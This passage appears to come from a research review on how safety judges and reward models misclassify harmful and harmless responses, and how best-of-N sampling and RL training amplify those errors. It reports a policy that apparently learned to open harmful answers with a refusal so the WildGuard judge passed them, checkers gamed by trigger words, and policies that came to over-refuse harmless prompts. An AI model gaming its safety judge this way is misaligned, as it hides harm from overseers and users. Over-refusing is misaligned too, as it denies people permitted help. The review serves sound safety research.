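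A second judge helps less than hoped, because judges miss many of the same responses. When Jev was confident about a response to a harmful prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict 97% to 98% of the time. GPT-4o-mini caught 23% to 65% of the confident misses that other models had identified, depending on the training run.

The reply is persuasive about which errors are hardest to remove, but it doesn't establish that missed harm is more common, and judges can share false alarms too. It is also a weaker answer to changes in training data than to changes in cut-offs or in the weight given to each kind of error. After training on Li and colleagues' relabelled pairs, a reward model correctly ranked many responses that it had ranked wrongly when trained on human labels, so different labels can fix some blind spots. However, these were mostly responses to questions that call for a plain refusal,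 and the study did not test whether new labels would also reduce the misses that several judges share.

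## What optimisation does to missed harms and false alarms

The error counts so far assume that a scorer checks each response once and passes or blocks it. Developers also use scores to optimise, either by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one or by training the policy to score higher. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, even when the scores are wrong. Even if missed harms and false alarms occur at the same rate, optimisation can make one far more damaging than the other.

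### Keeping the highest-scoring response

Suppose that 5% of a policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, and that the reward model gives a tenth of these a higher score than any other response. One response in 200 is then a missed harm with a top score. If an operator samples *N* responses, the chance that they include at least one of these is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^N$$

which is 0.5% for one response and about 7.7% for sixteen. Best-of-N picks such a response whenever it is there, so it reaches a user about 15 times as often with sixteen samples as with one.

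Sampling protects users from harmful responses that the reward model scores low, because almost any other response outscores them. A single response is harmful 5% of the time. With four samples, the user receives a harmful response about 2% of the time. This rate then rises with more samples, because harmful responses that the reward model overrates are more likely to be among them. From eleven samples onwards, the user would be safer with a single response.

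False alarms usually do less damage here. If the reward model also gives a bottom score to a tenth of the harmless responses, about 14 of 16 samples will still be harmless and correctly scored, and the operator loses little by discarding the rest. If the errors are independent, the chance of having no such sample is less than one in a trillion.

The errors may not be independent, though. A reward model that reacts to an alarming word in a request may score every helpful answer too low, and then drawing more samples won't help. It may also score needless refusals above good answers. If the policy refuses a harmless request 5% of the time, sixteen samples will include at least one refusal 56% of the time, and best-of-N will pick it. Selection amplifies any error that gives a bad response too high a score.

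In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) measured the effect on harm with real models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each of 714 red-teaming prompts. Llama-Guard-3 removed the responses it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected one of the rest. HarmBench's classifier then labelled the selected response as harmful or not.

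The rate of harmful choices depended on the reward model. With Beaver, from Peking University, the chosen response was harmful 9.1% of the time with one sample and 13.4% with 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and kept the same responses, filter and labels, the rate with 256 samples fell from 13.4% to 6.8%. In 1.6% of cases, only harmful responses had passed the filter, so neither reward model could choose a safe one. Beaver scored a harmful response above every harmless one in a further 11.7% of cases, and the Skywork model did so in 5.3%.

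These rates are approximate because the HarmBench classifier makes errors. But it labelled the same responses for both reward models, so its errors are less likely to explain the opposite trends. Given extra samples, a strong reward model can apparently undo some of the filter's misses, while a weaker one makes them worse.

Wachi and colleagues also proved that low average error doesn't guarantee safety. If some harmful responses pass the filter and outscore every harmless response, best-of-N will almost certainly pick one when *N* is large enough, however rare they are. In a simulation, 1% of responses were harmful and passed the filter, and their scores had five times as much random error as those of the harmless responses. Best-of-N picked a harmful response 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

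### Wrong answers with the highest scores

Researchers know more about how best-of-N affects correctness, because they can check thousands of answers to mathematics and programming problems automatically. Two studies from October 2026 examine when best-of-N selects wrong answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank all the responses to a prompt by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of responses at rank *u*, the expected quality of the response that best-of-N picks is

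$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor *Nu*^(*N*−1) gives most of the weight to the top ranks. With 64 samples, 47% of the picks come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% could easily go undetected in a benchmark that averages over all responses.

Such faults were rare in their data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure based only on the top scores at predicting where sampling more responses would hurt, so standard tests can help detect the problem.

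In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain how a reward model can prefer correct answers on average and still pick wrong ones. They scored 10,000 responses per problem with several leading reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were usually more spread out. The higher average favours correct answers when few responses are sampled, but with many samples the wider spread can give a wrong answer the highest score.

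If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}$$

samples, where *g* is the difference between the two average scores divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. The averages and variances in the paper put this point at about 18 samples for one reward model on school mathematics problems and at about a million for another on harder ones. These are rough illustrations, because real scores aren't exactly normal and the point differs from problem to problem.

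In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores varied more. More sampling still improved accuracy overall. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 samples to 39.5% with 8,192. But on the problems where accuracy eventually declined, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest-scoring wrong answer to a mathematics problem was usually one that the policy rarely gave. The paper suggests that reward models judge such answers badly because similar ones seldom appear in their training data. Sampling more answers produces more of these rare ones.

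These three studies measured correctness, not harm. Harmful responses could plausibly show the same pattern, since crude ones may score very low while a few polished ones score very high. To test this, researchers would need to compare the spread of scores for harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. Beaver and the Skywork model gave opposite results, which suggests that the answer will differ between reward models.

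### Averaging the worst cases

Some methods judge a policy by its CVaR, the average of its worst responses, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\right]$$

where *Z* is the value of a response and VaR_α(*Z*) is the value that marks off the worst fraction α. With α = 5% and 100 responses, this is the average of the five worst.

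Suppose that 95 of the 100 responses are worth 1 and the other five, which are harmful, are worth −10, so the true average of the worst 5% is −10. The table shows what a scorer would report if it gave each missed harm 1 and each false alarm −10.

| Responses and errors | Average of all 100 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful, no errors | 0.45 | −10 |
| Five harmful, two missed | 0.67 | −5.6 |
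| Five harmful, all missed | 1 | 1 |
| None harmful, five false alarms | 0.45 | −10 |
| Five harmful, no misses, five false alarms | −0.10 | −10 |

When the scorer misses two of the five harmful responses, two ordinary scores of 1 replace their scores among the five lowest, and the policy looks much safer than it is. If the scorer misses all five, the policy looks perfect.

False alarms distort the measure too. One false alarm lowers the worst-5% average of a harmless policy from 1 to −1.2, and five lower it to −10, the same as for a policy that does harm 5% of the time. But if the scorer has already caught five harmful responses, further false alarms don't change the average, because it is already −10.

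Risk-averse training raises this average instead of the overall one, and it relies on learned scores. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) measures safety with a single reward model, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses a learned cost model. If the reward or cost model scores a harmful response as acceptable, that response doesn't enter the group that the training tries to improve. Training then does little directly to discourage the response, although it may become less likely if it resembles others that the model scores as harmful.

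### Training with Jev as the reward

Training runs by Lee and colleagues show what happened to missed harm when a safety judge supplied the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps. The reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful for harmful prompts, and 1 minus its probability that the response was a refusal for other prompts. Some runs also rewarded helpfulness on these other prompts.

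Qwen3Guard, which played no part in the reward, judged which responses were harmful. Passed harm consists of the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as safe. Lee and colleagues measured it in two ways:

- The share of passed harm is its proportion of all harmful responses.
- The amount of passed harm is its proportion of all responses to harmful prompts.

In the main Llama run, these moved in opposite directions.

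| | First 50 steps | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, out of all responses to harmful prompts | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Share of passed harm | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Amount of passed harm | 1.48% | 0.54% |

The amount of harm that Jev passed fell by about 64%, but the rest of the harm fell by 72%, so passed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm. The policy was producing fewer of Jev's misses, so the larger share alone doesn't show that it had learned to exploit them.

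The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and in seven the fall was too large to attribute to chance. The share rose in nine of the 11. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced Qwen3Guard as the judge, the amount fell in ten. The human audit described earlier suggests that such judges overestimate the level of passed harm. The audit covered only late responses, so it can't confirm the decline.

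The results depended on the form of the reward. Two Llama runs used a yes-or-no reward, which was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Passed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. The success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests still fell, from 28.7% before training to about 16% in both runs, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have considered the yes-or-no reward a success.

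The training algorithm suggests a reason. It compares eight responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where *r* is the reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that Jev gives four responses a 2% probability of harm and the other four 6%. It passes all eight confidently. Under the yes-or-no reward, they all get 1, and the policy learns nothing from them. Under the probability reward, they get 0.98 or 0.94, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of about +1 and −1. If responses with a 6% probability are harmful more often than those with 2%, this training can reduce even harm that Jev confidently passes.

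Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their figures fit it. On Llama, 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts provided no signal under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% in the two matching runs with the probability reward.

The increase in passed harm under the yes-or-no reward was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, where one would expect subtle harm. Passed harm rose by 5.2 points on medical prompts and 6.7 points on mental-health prompts. On other prompts it rose by just over 1 point, which could be chance. But Lee and colleagues divided the prompts this way only after seeing the results, and there was no significant change on the health prompts when measured with gpt-oss.

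### Refusals during the Jev runs

Lower passed harm sometimes came with more over-refusal. Lee and colleagues tested the policies on 1,319 harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse. Before training, Llama refused 28.7% of them and Qwen 17.9%. The table shows the results of both runs for each arrangement.

| Policy and reward | Amount of passed harm, early → late | Harmless prompts refused after training |
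|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability | 1.48% → 0.54%; 1.74% → 1.30% | 25.6%; 15.7% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47%; 1.43% → 0.47% | 42.8%; 22.9% |
| Llama, GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 1.58% → 2.59%; 1.65% → 2.27% | 49.7%; 39.3% |
| Llama, yes-or-no | 2.41% → 3.93%; 2.00% → 3.74% | 9.0%; 24.0% |
| Qwen, probability | 1.62% → 1.19%; 1.14% → 0.45% | 47.8%; 76.9% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 1.34% → 0.42%; 1.02% → 0.03% | 70.2%; 26.6% |

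Both Qwen policies trained on Jev's probability alone refused far more harmless prompts than before training, although Jev had raised no confident false alarms in the earlier test. Refusing reliably earns the reward on harmful prompts, and a policy can start refusing other prompts too, even when the training penalises those refusals. Llama refused less often after training on the same reward, so the effect also depends on the policy.

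Llama refused more harmless prompts in both runs where GPT-4o-mini judged the uncertain cases. In the human audit, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless responses among such cases. These false alarms may have taught Llama to refuse, but another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini gave yes-or-no verdicts where Jev would have given a probability. Adding GPT-4o-mini also did not reduce passed harm. The rise in the table could be chance, but GPT-4o-mini could not catch harm in the responses that Jev confidently passed, because it never saw them.

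### WildGuard as the reward

Lee and colleagues repeated the probability-reward experiment on Llama with WildGuard in place of Jev. The two judges used to measure passed harm gave different results. With Qwen3Guard, passed harm hardly changed, going from 0.27% to 0.21% in one run and from 0.16% to 0.21% in the other. With gpt-oss, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% and from 1.18% to 1.54%, and the first of these increases was too large to be chance.

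The disagreement was mostly about responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 late responses of this kind unsafe. If gpt-oss labelled them correctly, the policy had learned to open harmful responses with a refusal, which led both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard to miss the harm.

The benchmark results are inconclusive. HarmBench's success rate fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3%, while the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031, which is consistent with the gpt-oss results. But the StrongREJECT score came from a fine-tuned grader, and graders of that kind produced many false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The human audit covered only runs with Jev, so no human has reviewed these responses.

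The share of harmful responses that WildGuard passed rose sharply by both judges' labels. In the run with the larger increase, it rose from 3% to 55% by Qwen3Guard's labels and from 10% to 66% by gpt-oss's. WildGuard was by then passing more than half of the remaining harmful responses with high confidence, so an operator who relied on its verdicts would have thought the policy almost perfectly safe.

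### Accuracy at the top of the scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model used in training mainly needs to be accurate about the best responses. This seems to imply that errors on harmful responses hardly matter.

Their argument starts from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected true quality of the trained policy's responses is

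$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of responses with score *u* and *w*(*u*) is the weight that the trained policy gives them. The exponential gives high scores enormous weight. With β = 0.1, responses in the top tenth of the scores go from 10% of the policy's output to 63%, while those in the bottom tenth fall to less than 0.01%.

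Zhang and colleagues then compare reward models that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses. If a model reverses the top tenth, a strongly optimised policy ends up producing responses from the bottom of that group. Reversing the worst tenth makes almost no difference. A policy can be nearly optimal even when its reward model ranks only the best tenth correctly.

However, reversing the worst tenth doesn't produce missed harms. The very worst response moves to the top of that group, but its score of 0.1 is still lower than that of any response outside the group. A missed harm has low true quality and a high score, so it falls in the part of the formula that has the most weight.

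Suppose that the worst 0.5% of responses receive the top 0.5% of scores and all other responses move down slightly. By the same formula, the trained policy produces these worst responses 4.9% of the time with β = 0.1, and 39% of the time with β = 0.01, which allows much stronger optimisation. The theorem therefore supports the concern about missed harm. The only errors it shows to be unimportant are those among responses that all score low, such as ranking a threat above a slur.

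The paper's experiments concern quality. The researchers used a language model to write criteria for grading responses, then refined the criteria by comparing pairs of good or excellent responses. For medical prompts, refining the criteria with varied, excellent responses raised the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 21.7% to 34.4%. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs from a stronger model, with ties counted as errors, and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs from a weaker one. Because accuracy improved on both sets of pairs, the experiment can't show that the improvement on the better responses caused the higher win rate.

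Comparing excellent responses can also reveal some subtle harm. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the new criteria required recommending urgent imaging, which only one answer did. But this method won't reveal harmful responses that are missing from the comparisons. To find those, a developer would have to search high-scoring responses for bad ones as well as excellent ones.

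### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Research on tasks with checkable answers helps explain why some errors ruin training and others only slow it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of programs and models that check answers during reinforcement learning. A checker makes a false acceptance when it rewards a wrong answer, and a false rejection when it doesn't reward a correct one. A false acceptance corresponds to a missed harm.

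If the errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of correct ones has the same *J*, 0.3, as one that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. In a programming experiment at this value of *J*, false acceptances lowered the final score slightly more than false rejections did. The score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for a checker without errors.

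The damage can be much greater if a policy learns what triggers the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker, but fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python" and stalled at 64.3% when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it earned too little reward for the policy to adopt it.

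A low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak reassurance. In another test, the checker accepted numbers within a certain distance of the right answer. A second version accepted errors on only one side, which halved the range. This version made fewer false acceptances at first, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than the one trained with the first version, apparently because the reward pushed the policy's answers in one direction.

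Some false acceptances do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs, and found only a limited average effect on new problems. Larger models or longer runs might exploit the tests more. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its experiments do not establish that false acceptances are inherently worse than false rejections.

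In safety training, a missed harm is most dangerous if the policy can reproduce it at will, as it may have done in the WildGuard runs by opening with a refusal. A dangerous dose that a judge overlooks in one medical answer gives the policy no general trick to learn. But every chatbot can already refuse any prompt, so a policy can easily learn to exploit a scorer that overrates refusals.
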